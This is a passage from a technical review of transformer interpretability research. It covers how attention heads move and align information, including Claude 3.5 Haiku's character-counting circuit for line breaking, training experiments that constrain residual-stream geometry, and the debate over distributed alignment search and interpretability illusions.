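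The same freedom affects an older result. In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) decoded the outputs of GPT-2 Medium's heads into vocabulary tokens before and after multiplying them by $W_O$. For 100 factual prompts that the model completed correctly, they compared the top 50 tokens with those decoded from the attention block's output, the layer's output and the model's final state. They found no relationship before the multiplication by $W_O$, but afterwards the overlap grew with depth, apart from a drop in the last layers.

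Katz and Belinkov conclude that the values belong to a different space and that $W_O$ moves them into the one shared by the rest of the model. But a head's internal coordinates have no fixed relation to the vocabulary, so decoding them directly should fail whatever the head does. The overlap after $W_O$, which grows with depth, is more informative because it shows that deeper heads write content closer to what the readout can use. Katz and Belinkov didn't intervene on the heads in this comparison, so the evidence is correlational.

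Heads also read from fewer dimensions than they could. In Qwen3-0.6B, each head's queries and keys have 128 dimensions, but *Scaling Attention via Feature Sparsity* (2026) reports that about 50 to 60 typically account for 90% of the variation. This measure differs from Wang and colleagues' effective rank, so the percentages aren't comparable.

### Channels between particular heads

Some heads communicate through only one or two dimensions. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found such channels in GPT-2 small by comparing the directions one head writes to with those a later head reads from.

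The experiments used a task that earlier researchers had already traced through the model. Given "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Duplicate-token heads detect that John has appeared twice. Inhibition heads use this information to steer a later "mover" head away from John, and the mover head copies Mary to the output.

To measure the connection between two heads, Merullo and colleagues started with a score from Elhage and colleagues:

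$$\frac{\|W_\text{read}\, W_{OV}\|_F}{\|W_\text{read}\|_F\, \|W_{OV}\|_F}$$

$W_{OV}$ belongs to the earlier head, and $W_\text{read}$ is the later head's QK or OV matrix, depending on where the information enters. When it enters through the query, $W_\text{read}$ is the transpose of the QK matrix. The norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For whole matrices, the score was too noisy to be useful, since pairs of heads known to work together didn't reliably score higher than random pairs.

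The picture became much clearer when they split the earlier head's OV matrix into its 64 components and scored each one separately. For one component, the gain cancels and the score reduces to

$$\frac{\|W_\text{read}\, u_i\|}{\|W_\text{read}\|_F}$$

which measures how strongly the later head reads the direction $u_i$. In one inhibition head, a single component scored five standard deviations above the average of that head's components. The other inhibition heads also had one dominant component, and the duplicate-token head had two.

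The researchers tested these channels by editing the weights. They measured inhibition as the mover head's attention to Mary minus its attention to the first John. Removing only the top-scoring component from one inhibition head reduced this difference by 7% to 14% in most cases, though the edit had little effect for one of the four heads.

Another experiment kept only one component in each inhibition head. When this was the component that the mover head reads most strongly, the inhibition score fell from about 0.7 to 0.3. When it was the component with the largest gain, the score fell to 0.04. Writing strongly to a direction therefore does little if the later head doesn't read that direction.

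They then replaced an inhibition head's output with a vector along its channel and varied the vector's size and sign. One sign steered the mover head away from the first name and the other away from the second, regardless of which name appeared twice. So the channel carries a name's position in the list, not the name itself.

Steering a head's attention does not necessarily change the model's answer, so they also swapped the contents of the inhibition channels between pairs of similar prompts. This removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the correct name and changed its answer to match in 35% of cases. For comparison, a single direction that other researchers had optimised for the task removed 111.5% (reversing the preference slightly) and changed 45.1% of the answers. Although the names themselves stay where they were, this is the strongest evidence for relocation in a pretrained model,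 because the writer, the channel and the reader are all known and the interventions have the expected effects.

A few dimensions can hold only a limited amount of information, however. Merullo and colleagues gave the model a list of items, repeated all but one in a different order, and asked for the missing item. They could direct the mover head to different items on the list by varying the values in three channels together, but this began to fail at around nine or ten items. When they set the channels to match the correct position, accuracy rose from 64% to 86% for three items, and reached about 51% for eight. They had to know the answer to choose the setting, so the result shows that the mover head responds to the channels, but not that the model could find the right setting itself.

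The induction circuit seems to work differently. Merullo and colleagues also looked for a channel between a previous-token head and an induction head in GPT-2 small but found no component that stood out. We would expect this because an induction head has to tell thousands of tokens apart, while one number can distinguish the first name from the second. In Muşat and colleagues' toy model, the copy has a separate direction for every token.

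They found a similar one-component channel between an inhibition head and a mover head in Pythia-160m. But with rotary position embedding, which most current models use, a head has a different QK product for every distance between tokens. This method therefore doesn't apply directly when the information enters through queries or keys.

### Selecting meaning or spelling

Heads can also separate different kinds of information about the same word. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which copy exact tokens, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of whole words. With the token heads disabled, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied word for word. Models relied on the concept heads for tasks such as translating single words.

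The workshop paper *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) added up the OV matrices of the 80 strongest concept heads in Llama 2 7B and multiplied each word's state by the total. It then tested analogies by arithmetic, such as whether Athens − Greece + China was closer to Beijing than to any other word in the set. Accuracy rose from 47% with the original states to 80% with the transformed ones. The same method with token heads worked better for many changes of spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing.

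Rotating all the states and scaling them by the same amount would leave every word's nearest neighbour unchanged, so accuracy would have stayed at 47%. The improvement must therefore come from unequal gains, which shrink interfering information, such as a word's spelling when the analogy is about meaning.

Each head reads from and writes to at most 128 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions, but the sum of 80 heads' OV matrices discards no direction completely. Keeping only the sum's 256 strongest directions didn't reduce accuracy. Summing the OV matrices of all the model's heads gave worse results on most tasks, so the choice of heads mattered.

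The model never applies this combined matrix, because the 80 heads are in different layers and attend to different tokens. The researchers applied all of the heads' weights to one state at once, and they didn't test whether any later component reads the resulting subspace. The experiment shows what these heads select, but the causal evidence that the model relies on them comes from the earlier study, which disabled them.

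### Aligning classes with their labels

To classify inputs, a model must represent the classes differently, and the difference must lie along directions that the readout uses. In *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) studied how these two properties develop during in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt. They tested seven Llama and Gemma models on tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive or negative, usually with eight examples in the prompt. Their main results are for Llama 2 70B.

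*Separability* was measured by training a linear classifier on the states at the last token and testing it on new cases. *Alignment* was measured in several ways, including the accuracy of the logit lens and how much of the variation between states lay along the difference between two labels' readout vectors. The readout is linear, so it can't distinguish two classes better than the best linear classifier. It matches that classifier only if the classes differ along the direction between their labels' readout vectors and no other token scores higher.

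Separability rose in the early layers and then levelled off, while alignment rose sharply in later ones. Without examples in the prompt, separability was almost as high, but alignment stayed low and accuracy was about 80 percentage points lower. The model still had most of the information it needed to classify the text, but not in a form that produced the right label.

The researchers then disabled the 10% of heads that behaved most like previous-token heads, and separately the 10% that behaved most like induction heads:

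| Heads disabled | Accuracy | Main effect on the states |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.57% | – |
| Random heads | 79.13% | Negligible |
| Previous-token heads | 33.11% | Lower separability |
| Induction heads | 2.50% | Lower alignment |

Accuracy can fall far below the rate expected from guessing among the labels because the model can output any token in its vocabulary. The experiment is causal evidence that induction heads are needed for alignment and that separability largely survives without them.

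A rotation onto the readout could explain this, since it would leave separability unchanged and could greatly improve alignment. But adding a vector along the label's direction can do the same, and Yang and colleagues attribute the result to induction heads copying labels from the examples into the final position.

When a prompt had no examples, adding the induction heads' outputs from prompts with examples to the model's state at layer 30 raised accuracy substantially. Adding these vectors is therefore enough to produce much of the benefit of examples, without rotating the existing state.

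Yang and colleagues also argue that later layers filter out information irrelevant to the task. They base this on a measure of how much of each important direction at one layer lies in the space that the next layer's states span. But this measure can be low even if nothing has been removed, because a large new component can change the direction along which the states vary, as in the two-dimensional plurality example.

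## How Claude 3.5 Haiku aligns two counts to break lines

An attention head can also rotate information just to compare it with something else, without moving it. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most explicit example. It traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to end a line of text, from counting characters to the final prediction.

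### The task

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict a newline whenever the next word won't fit. The right prediction depends on how many characters are on the current line, how wide the lines are and how long the next word is. The model's input doesn't include these lengths directly, because tokens don't come with character counts.

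In one prompt, the limit is 50 characters per line and the last line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which takes up 42. The next word should be "aluminum", but adding it and the space before it would bring the line to 51 characters, so the correct prediction is a newline. If the atomic number in the prompt is changed to 50, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to 46, so the model should write it.

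For larger tests, the researchers removed the newlines from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width.

### A count stored on a curve

A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the number of characters so far with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but the model doesn't store the count along a single direction. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and needed six dimensions to capture 95% of the variance among these averages. Within those dimensions, the averages form a winding curve that looks like a helix in the first three.

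A linear probe can work well on a curve like this. For example, the points $(\cos \omega p,\ \sin \omega p,\ p/100)$ form a helix in three dimensions, and a probe that uses only the third coordinate predicts $p$ perfectly.

The researchers first noticed the curve through crosscoder features. Ten features respond to the character count, each over its own range, and the ranges get wider as the count grows. At the word "called" in the example, the features covering roughly 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters are both active. A weighted sum of the ten features' vectors closely follows the whole curve.

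A curve that winds through a few dimensions keeps the vectors at similar lengths, with neighbouring counts close together and distant ones apart. If the model placed 150 counts along a single line, it would need either very long vectors for the high counts or gaps too small to tell neighbours apart. Normalisation would make this worse by removing differences in length. If the model gave each count its own perpendicular direction, it would use up 150 dimensions, and 42 would be no more similar to 43 than to 142.

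Squeezing the counts into a few dimensions has a visible side effect. Suppose they lie on a closed loop and the ideal similarity between two counts is high for neighbours and zero for all others. The best low-dimensional approximation keeps only the strongest waves in this pattern, so the similarity between counts $p$ and $q$ becomes

$$s(p, q) = \sum_{k} a_k^2 \cos\big(k\omega(p - q)\big)$$

where $k$ runs over the few frequencies that remain and $a_k$ is the size of each wave. A sum of a few cosines can't stay at zero over a long range. It drops below zero as the counts move apart and then rises again. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing, and they found it in the average activations, the probes and the feature vectors. Haiku's curve is close to this ideal but not identical. Waves of this kind explained up to 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components, partly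 because the model represents large counts less precisely.

### Turning one count onto another

Haiku stores the width of each line at the newline that ends it. Later in the network, attention heads called boundary heads compare this width with the current character count. The query from the current token carries the count $i$, and the key from an earlier newline carries the width $k$.

The 2026 archival version of *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* gives the cosines between probes trained for every count and probes trained for every width. In the residual stream, the cosines are highest when the count equals the width, but never exceed about 0.25. Multiplying the count probes by a boundary head's $W_Q$ and the width probes by its $W_K$ maps them into the head's query–key space, where the highest cosines are close to 1 and each count lines up with a width slightly larger than itself. A randomly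 chosen head from the same layer shows almost no pattern. The boundary head therefore attends strongly to the newline when the line is nearly full, whatever the line's width.

The cosine of 1 is weaker evidence than it seems, because changes to a head's queries and keys can alter the cosine even when they cancel out in the attention score. The probe weights are also only a proxy for the activations that the head reads. But the researchers also measured attention on real text, and each boundary head's attention to the newline peaked at a particular number of characters remaining, as expected from the weights.

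### A worked example on a circle

Suppose the model stores the count as a point on a circle in the first two dimensions of the stream, at 6 degrees per character, and the width in the same way in the third and fourth:

$$c_i = \begin{pmatrix} \cos 6i° \\ \sin 6i° \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w_k = \begin{pmatrix} \cos 6k° \\ \sin 6k° \end{pmatrix}$$

The two circles lie in perpendicular planes, so the stored count and width have a dot product of zero whatever their values. To compare them, a head can use

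$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & R^\top \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{score} = (R\,c_i) \cdot w_k = \cos\big(6(k - i - \delta)°\big)$$

where $R$ rotates the count forward by $6\delta$ degrees. The score peaks when exactly $\delta$ characters remain.

When $\delta = 11$ and there are 42 characters on a 50-character line, the count is at 252 degrees and the head turns it by 66 degrees to 318. The width is at 300 degrees, so the two are 18 degrees apart and the score is 0.95. With 72 characters on an 80-character line, both points start at different angles, but they are still 18 degrees apart after the turn, so the score is the same.

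One head isn't enough, because its score is the same on either side of the peak. A second head with a different offset removes the ambiguity:

| Characters remaining | Score with $\delta = 11$ | Score with $\delta = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 11 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 17 | 0.81 | 0.31 |

Haiku solves the same problem in a similar way. One of its boundary heads produces similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. Two other boundary heads in the same layer have different offsets, and the three heads together distinguish the whole range. Each head's output varies almost entirely along one direction, because the main change is in how strongly the head attends to the newline. The sum of the three outputs traces a curve in two dimensions, which account for 92% of the variance in the representation of characters remaining.

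A circle at 6 degrees per character also repeats every 60 characters, so 8 characters remaining looks the same as 68. Adding a slower circle would fix this, which is one reason for the model to use more than two dimensions. A single dimension would not work, because if the model stored the count and the width as lengths along two fixed directions, the score could only be proportional to $i \times k$, which grows with both numbers and doesn't peak when they match.

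The rotated count $R\,c_i$ exists only as part of the head's query, so the head doesn't rotate the residual stream itself. The match between the query and the newline's key only determines how much the head copies from the newline.

Haiku's heads may not perform a rotation in the strict sense. A rotation can slide a circle exactly along itself. It can do the same for a curve made of several waves by turning each wave's plane by its own angle, but not for most winding curves. Gurnee and colleagues show that a linear map can slide Haiku's curve along itself, but they don't report whether the map preserves lengths and angles, as a rotation would. One could check this by restricting the QK matrix to the count and width subspaces and testing whether it scales every direction there by the same factor.

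### Deciding whether the word fits

The model still has to compare the space left on the line with the length of the next word. The researchers took activations from about 90% of the way through the network and averaged them for each number of characters remaining and, separately, for each next-token length. The two sets of averages varied in nearly perpendicular subspaces, each along a gently curved path.

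This makes the decision easy to read. If $r$ characters remain and the next word needs $\ell$, a component that reads $r$ from one direction and $\ell$ from another can calculate $r - \ell$ with a single set of weights, and the word fits if the result is zero or more. If both quantities were stored along the same direction, the stream would hold only their sum. The model then couldn't tell 9 remaining and 8 needed, where the word fits, from 8 remaining and 9 needed, where it doesn't.

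The boundary between the two cases, drawn from the averages, predicted newlines in real text with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the errors arose because Haiku predicted a different next word from the one in the text.

The near-perpendicular arrangement is weaker evidence of a special design than it may appear, because any two unrelated low-dimensional subspaces are nearly perpendicular in a wide residual stream. The decision would also remain linear at other angles, as long as the two directions weren't parallel. The arrangement doesn't require a rotation either, because the boundary heads could have written the number of characters remaining into dimensions that didn't encode the word length.

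### Building the curve by addition

Attention heads in the first two layers build the character-count curve. Their outputs affect the count about four times as much as those of the feed-forward layers. In layer 0, the output of each of the five most important heads lies almost along a single ray, and the curve appears only when these outputs are summed. These five heads predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, which rises to 0.97 with 11 heads from the first two layers.

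Each head roughly estimates the current line's length from the number of tokens since the last newline. One head in layer 0 attends to the newline for about the first four tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over the four to eight most recent tokens. While it attends to the newline, it writes a vector that represents a short line. After that, it writes a vector for a longer line, based on an average of about four characters per token, and adjusts for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Other heads switch at different points in the line. The layer 1 heads work the same way but can also use the layer 0 estimate to produce a more precise one.

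### Interventions and illusions

To test whether the model uses the count, Gurnee and colleagues removed its subspace from one early layer. This made predictions much worse when the next token was a newline and had little effect otherwise. They also changed the count directly. In the aluminum prompt, they subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for some other count $c$:

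$$h' = h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

They made the change in three neighbouring early layers at the last token, with a matching change at the token before it. Changing only the six-dimensional subspace was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. A similar experiment on the two-dimensional subspace for characters remaining also changed the prediction.

The researchers then used their findings about the heads to interfere with the model's line breaking. In git diffs, which list changes between versions of a file, the string "@@" can mark a new place to start counting. Some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attend to this string. Inserting it in the aluminum prompt, without changing the line's length, drew these heads' attention away from the previous newline and disrupted the newline prediction, which had a probability of 0.79 in the original prompt.

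The researchers also tried 180 two-character strings in the same positions. Most lowered the newline's probability moderately and left it as the top prediction. A few disrupted the prediction badly, and these were mostly strings that appear in code or as delimiters. Strings that diverted more of the counting heads' attention tended to have a larger effect. "@@" also misled the model when the researchers asked it directly which of two pieces of text was shorter. The model's answers were consistent with counting only the characters after "@@".

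These tests show that the model uses the counts and that the counting heads' attention matters. The evidence for the rotation itself comes from the boundary heads' weights and attention patterns. A direct test would change the offset in a boundary head's QK matrix and check whether the model breaks lines earlier or later by the corresponding number of characters.

Line-breaking was also a favourable case to study because researchers can label every token with its exact count and plot the resulting curve, which they can't do for a concept such as deception. Even here, Gurnee and colleagues leave some steps unexplained, including how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines and how it handles words made of several tokens.

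### Replications in open models

The curve appears in many open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested five model families on text wrapped at 150 characters. Newline accuracy ranged from 12.3% in the smallest GPT-2 to 78.1% in a Gemma 2 model, and size didn't explain the differences. Pythia-410m scored 63.8%, while the much larger GPT-2 XL reached 19.7%. The best linear probes had an $R^2$ of 0.363 in GPT-2 and 0.868 in Gemma 2 9B, and they never came from the first two layers, unlike in Haiku. Outside GPT-2, three dimensions held 93.9% to 98.2% of the variance among the averages.

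T-Tech also found that in the stronger models the curve completes a turn about every 155 characters, which is close to the line width. This match could come from the method as much as from the models, because the principal components of almost any smoothly changing curve look like waves whose length depends on the range of the data.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) add causal evidence from Llama 3.1 8B. They found a similar helix at layer 5, the layer where T-Tech's probe for that model worked best. Removing the helix's three dimensions made the model's line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect.

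Neither study examined whether heads align one curve with another. In the workshop paper *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for "twisting" by heads in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-4B, using other ordered quantities such as bracket depth and code indentation. They compared the distances between average activations before and after multiplying by a head's $W_Q$. Their twist score is 1 minus the correlation between the two sets of distances. The highest score for indentation was 0.803 in Qwen3-4B, where the heads also kept the levels in order, but only 0.214 and 0.331 in the Gemma models. Scores for bracket depth were at most 0.131.

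However, a rotation preserves every distance, so a head that only rotated the averages would score 0. A high score therefore indicates that the head stretches or discards some directions. The study also leaves out the keys, so it can't show whether a head aligns two quantities.

*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) is the closest replication, although two of the three researchers also worked on the Haiku study. They found three heads in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct that track how much remains before a target length. The model uses these heads when it writes a sentence with a set number of words, and when a prompt contains several strings of equal length and the next one has to match.

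In the second task, the model stores the target length at the delimiter that closes each string. Dunefsky and colleagues gave the model strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters but replaced the activations at the delimiters with activations from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the next string would end near the shorter length.

Dunefsky and colleagues also compared the heads' actual queries and keys, after subtracting the average of each. The queries for different positions and the keys for different target lengths formed similar curves, and the cosines showed the same ringing as in Haiku. For two of the heads, a query matched a key best when the current position roughly equalled the target length. The third responded earlier, when more of the string remained. All three share one key matrix, so the difference in offset must come from their query matrices. They didn't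 compare the two curves in the residual stream, so it's unclear how much of the alignment these heads produce and how much was already there.

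## Experiments that change the geometry

To find out whether a model's predictions depend on the geometry of its residual stream, researchers have to change that geometry and see what happens. Oskin did this with his 125-million-parameter models, first by rotating parts of trained networks and then by training new ones with some of the geometry fixed in advance.

### Turning attention's values towards the readout

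In these models, the attention heads' outputs stay 75 to 96 degrees away from the final prediction at every layer. Oskin rotated each head's value vectors by a small angle towards the readout, let the head average them across tokens as usual, and measured the rise in next-token loss. For comparison, he rotated the values by the same angle in random directions.

| Angle | Damage relative to a random rotation | The same ratio without averaging across tokens |
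|---|---|---|
| 10° | 64 (38 to 82 across five models) | 1.05 |
| 20° | 84 (71 to 107) | 1.14 |
| 40° | 16 | – |

The ratio falls at 40 degrees because a rotation that large damages the model whatever its direction. Oskin explains the results by how averaging would affect predictions. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, and the stream at the current position gives them scores of 0 and 4, so B has a probability of 98%. An earlier position has scores of 4 and 0, because A came next there. If a head's values carry these scores, and the head gives the earlier position a weight of 0.9 and the current one 0.1, it adds (3.6, 0.4) to the current scores. They become (3.6, 4.4), and B's probability drops to 69%. If the values instead lie along directions that the readout ignores, the head can mix them without making the prediction less certain.

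The right-hand column is the main evidence for this explanation, but its value depends on the baseline used to measure damage. A model whose heads can't combine tokens already predicts badly. If the baseline is the intact model, that loss would make up most of the damage measured for both rotations and push the ratio towards 1, whatever their direction. The ratio is informative only if the baseline is a model whose heads already can't combine tokens.

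Feed-forward layers, which don't mix tokens, also write at about 85 degrees from the prediction through most of the network. Oskin suggests this is because they share a workspace with attention. Some heads do write to the readout, since mover heads copy names to the output and induction heads copy labels. The insulation may therefore hold for heads on average rather than for every head.

### Training with a different geometry

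If keeping content away from the readout is useful, forcing it onto the readout during training should be costly. Oskin added a penalty for every layer whose logit-lens prediction $p_l$ differed from the final one:

$$\frac{\alpha}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{KL}\big(p_\text{final}\,\|\,p_l\big)\Big]$$

As he raised $\alpha$, the strength of the penalty, the angle between the middle layers and the readout fell from 75 degrees to 15. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 19 to 28, and accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of guessing a passage's last word, fell from 27% to 14%. But the penalty also increases when an early layer hasn't yet computed the answer, so the loss of quality may not come from the geometry.

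He then penalised only the angle between each layer's token scores and the final scores. Six of fifteen runs produced usable models, with nearly normal benchmark results. Inside these models, the feed-forward layers contributed +9,103 to the answer's score and attention contributed −8,113, whereas in ordinary models the feed-forward layers contribute +255 and attention almost nothing. Oskin thinks attention was cancelling the blur that it would otherwise cause. However, neither the angle penalty nor the final normalisation limits how large the writes can grow, so large, opposing writes might have been an easy way to satisfy the penalty. Limiting their size would help to test this.

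Next, he set targets of 90 degrees from the readout for the first six layers and 0 degrees for the last six. Six of eight runs diverged. The two that finished met the targets, with perplexities of 20.6 and 33.0. He classed ordinary runs with perplexities of 21.6 to 39.5 as unusable, so arguably only one of the eight succeeded.

Finally, he kept these targets but inserted a fixed 90-degree rotation into the residual stream between the two halves. The dense version of the rotation mixes all the coordinates, while the sparse version swaps them in pairs and flips one sign in each pair.

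| Training | Usable runs | Perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy | Effective dimensions in layers 0–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 of 9 | 19.2 | 26.6% | 24 |
| Every layer on the readout (angle penalty) | 6 of 15 | 19.5 | 25.8% | 14 |
| Two-phase targets | 2 of 8 | 20.6 and 33.0 | 23.7% and 16.1% | 4 to 22 |
| Two-phase targets and dense rotation | 7 of 8 | 19.3 | 25.7% | 54 |
| Two-phase targets and sparse rotation | 9 of 9 | 19.2 | 26.0% | 30 |

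The number of effective dimensions, a measure similar to effective rank, is more than twice as high with the sparse rotation as with the angle penalty. Quality is almost the same, so benchmark scores alone would not show these differences.

Oskin's choice of which rotation to insert made little difference. Across 25 runs with 13 different rotations, LAMBADA accuracy averaged 26.3% and no rotation stood out, though he excluded one run that diverged and one that he stopped early. He also chose a random set of axes before training and got the early layers to organise their activity along them, which raised perplexity by 0.4.

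Oskin argues that the inserted rotation helps by supplying a ready-made frame, so the model doesn't have to find one while also meeting the targets. The inserted rotation doesn't rotate the answer onto the readout. A rotation fitted across the boundary still captured only 0.38 of the change, as in ordinary models.

The architecture suggests a simpler explanation. If the stream after the inserted rotation $R$ is $s = Rt$, we can rewrite the later layers to work on $t$ instead. Apart from LayerNorm's mean subtraction, the result is an ordinary transformer with the readout $W_U R$. Because the embeddings are tied, a token with input vector $e$ now has the readout vector $R^\top e$. For these 90-degree rotations,

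$$R^\top = -R, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e \cdot R^\top e = 0$$

The rotation therefore makes every token's input and readout vectors perpendicular. It may also make the targets easier to meet, because it can turn a vector perpendicular to the readout vector into alignment with it. Training a model with separate input and output embeddings but no inserted rotation would show how much of the benefit comes from separating the two.

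With so few runs, chance would produce a difference as large as 2 of 8 against 7 of 8 about 4% of the time. For ordinary training against the sparse rotation, that probability is about 8%, and those runs also had different training losses. The quality averages cover only usable runs, so they don't reflect the failures. All of these runs used the same architecture, model size and body of text, and the results need independent replication.

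### Early exits in larger models

Engineers train larger models in a similar way so that the models can stop computing early on easy tokens. *LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava et al., 2024) trained Llama models to predict the next token from every layer through one shared readout. Applying this loss to all layers at every step slowed training and made the last layer less accurate, so *LayerSkip* applied it to a few layers at a time or added layers gradually, and gave later layers more weight.

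This agrees with the first of Oskin's penalties, but it doesn't test his explanation. Early layers have done less computation, so making them predict well could take capacity from the rest of the network whichever subspace holds their content. The harm to the full model may also be avoidable. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) cites earlier work in which weighted losses at every layer did not harm the full model's performance in small decoders. According to Oskin, research on early exits reports speed and accuracy but not the effect on the model's representations.

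### Rotations that researchers choose

Some interpretability methods rotate activations even if the model never does. The best known is distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced to find a subspace that carries a particular variable. The procedure is as follows:

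1. Choose a variable that the model might compute, such as whether two items match.
2. Run the model on a base input and a source input, and record their activations $h_b$ and $h_s$ at one location.
3. Rotate both activations, replace the first $k$ coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotate the result back.
4. Let the model finish, and compare its output with the output one would expect if only the chosen variable had changed.
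5. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to improve the match, without changing the model.

If the columns of $V$ are the $k$ directions that the rotation maps to those first coordinates, the new activation is

$$h' = h_b + V V^\top (h_s - h_b)$$

In one of their examples, a small network has to output "true" only when both of its inputs are 1. It rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, adds the two resulting numbers and outputs "true" if the sum is above 1.8. The rotation turns (0, 1) into (−0.34, 0.94) and (1, 1) into (0.60, 1.28). Suppose we want to change the first input of (0, 1) to 1. If we copy over only the first rotated number from the (1, 1) case, we get (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the network wrongly outputs "false". If we instead undo the rotation, swap the first input and rotate again, we get (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

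This network does rotate its inputs, but the method requires only that the variable lie along some combination of coordinates. The learned rotation describes a subspace at one location, not how anything changes between layers. Most of the rotation is arbitrary because only the span of $V$ affects the result, so the version in *MIB* (2025), an interpretability benchmark, learns only the $k$ directions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method to learn $k$ as well.

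Even a perfect score on swapping experiments can be misleading about what a subspace represents. Geiger and colleagues found a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word's meaning implied another's, and swapping it always had the expected effect. But they could split it into separate representations of the two words, so it did not represent the relation itself.

### A patch that opens a dormant path

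A learned subspace can also change the output through a path that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example with three hidden units. For an input $x$, the hidden state is $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3 = x$. Only the third unit carries $x$ to the output. The first also varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second would affect the output but is always zero.

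Patching the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, as if the patch had replaced the signal, but the third unit hasn't changed. The patch has used the variation in the first unit to activate the second.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small when it chose between the names John and Mary. Earlier work had found that the feed-forward layer just after some of the inhibition heads did little to pass on which name appeared twice. Makelov's team still used distributed alignment search to find a direction carrying this information among that layer's hidden neurons, and another in the residual stream.

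| What they patched | Preference for the correct name removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All of the layer's hidden neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| The learned direction among those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that the layer's output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" reports that patching all the neurons in a feed-forward layer didn't weaken the model's preference for the correct name, but patching one direction in their activation space nearly halved it. Removing the part of that direction that can't influence the layer's output eliminated most of the effect. The paper argues that patching the residual stream is less prone to such misleading results. One reason may be that at least 2,304 of the feed-forward layer's 3,072 hidden dimensions have no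 effect on its output, whereas many later components read the residual stream.

Several developers of distributed alignment search rejected the word "illusion", arguing that the patches reveal facts about how networks represent information. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) applied the test in the table's third row to the three-unit network's genuine signal, $(0, 0, 1)$. Removing the part that doesn't affect the output leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction also fails the test.

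Their calculation doesn't scale the shortened vector back to length 1, although Makelov and colleagues did so in their code. With rescaling, the output is 5 for both the genuine direction and the misleading one. The test therefore can't distinguish them in this network, because the output depends on only one direction of the hidden state. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this example, since rotating the hidden coordinates would swap the two directions' roles. In a real transformer, a similar rotation would have to mix the activations of different components.

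The second objection is more persuasive. Wu and colleagues regard changing 4% of answers, compared with about 70% in the residual stream, as a failure to find anything. They also object that the factual recall experiment learned a direction from a single pair of facts, because such a direction can simply produce the answer it was trained on. They recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones. This is a useful safeguard, as is comparing a subspace patch with a patch of the whole component, but a dormant path that works for every example would still pass a test on new ones.

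Wu and colleagues also used the method to locate the layer where the name information enters the stream. Patching one learned direction changed the answer as expected in about 11% of cases just before that layer, 48% in its attention output and 69% after it. We would expect this pattern if attention adds the information there.

### Finding subspaces without labels

Huang and Hahn (2026), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, published at the ICLR conference, learn a rotation without choosing a variable first. They assume that some features exclude one another, as when the previous token is "the" and so can't be anything else, and that the model stores each such group in its own subspace. They rotate the activations, split the coordinates into blocks, and minimise the distance from each activation to its nearest neighbour within each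 block:

$$\min_R \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}\sum_{n} \text{dist}\big(\hat h_n^{(s)},\, \hat h_{n^*}^{(s)}\big), \qquad \hat h_n = R\,h_n$$

Here $s$ runs over the blocks, $n$ over the $N$ activations, and $n^*$ is the nearest neighbour of $n$ in that block. If a block contains one group, its points lie near a few lines and have close neighbours, whereas the points in a block that mixes groups are spread over many combinations. The method merges two blocks when they still share a lot of information.

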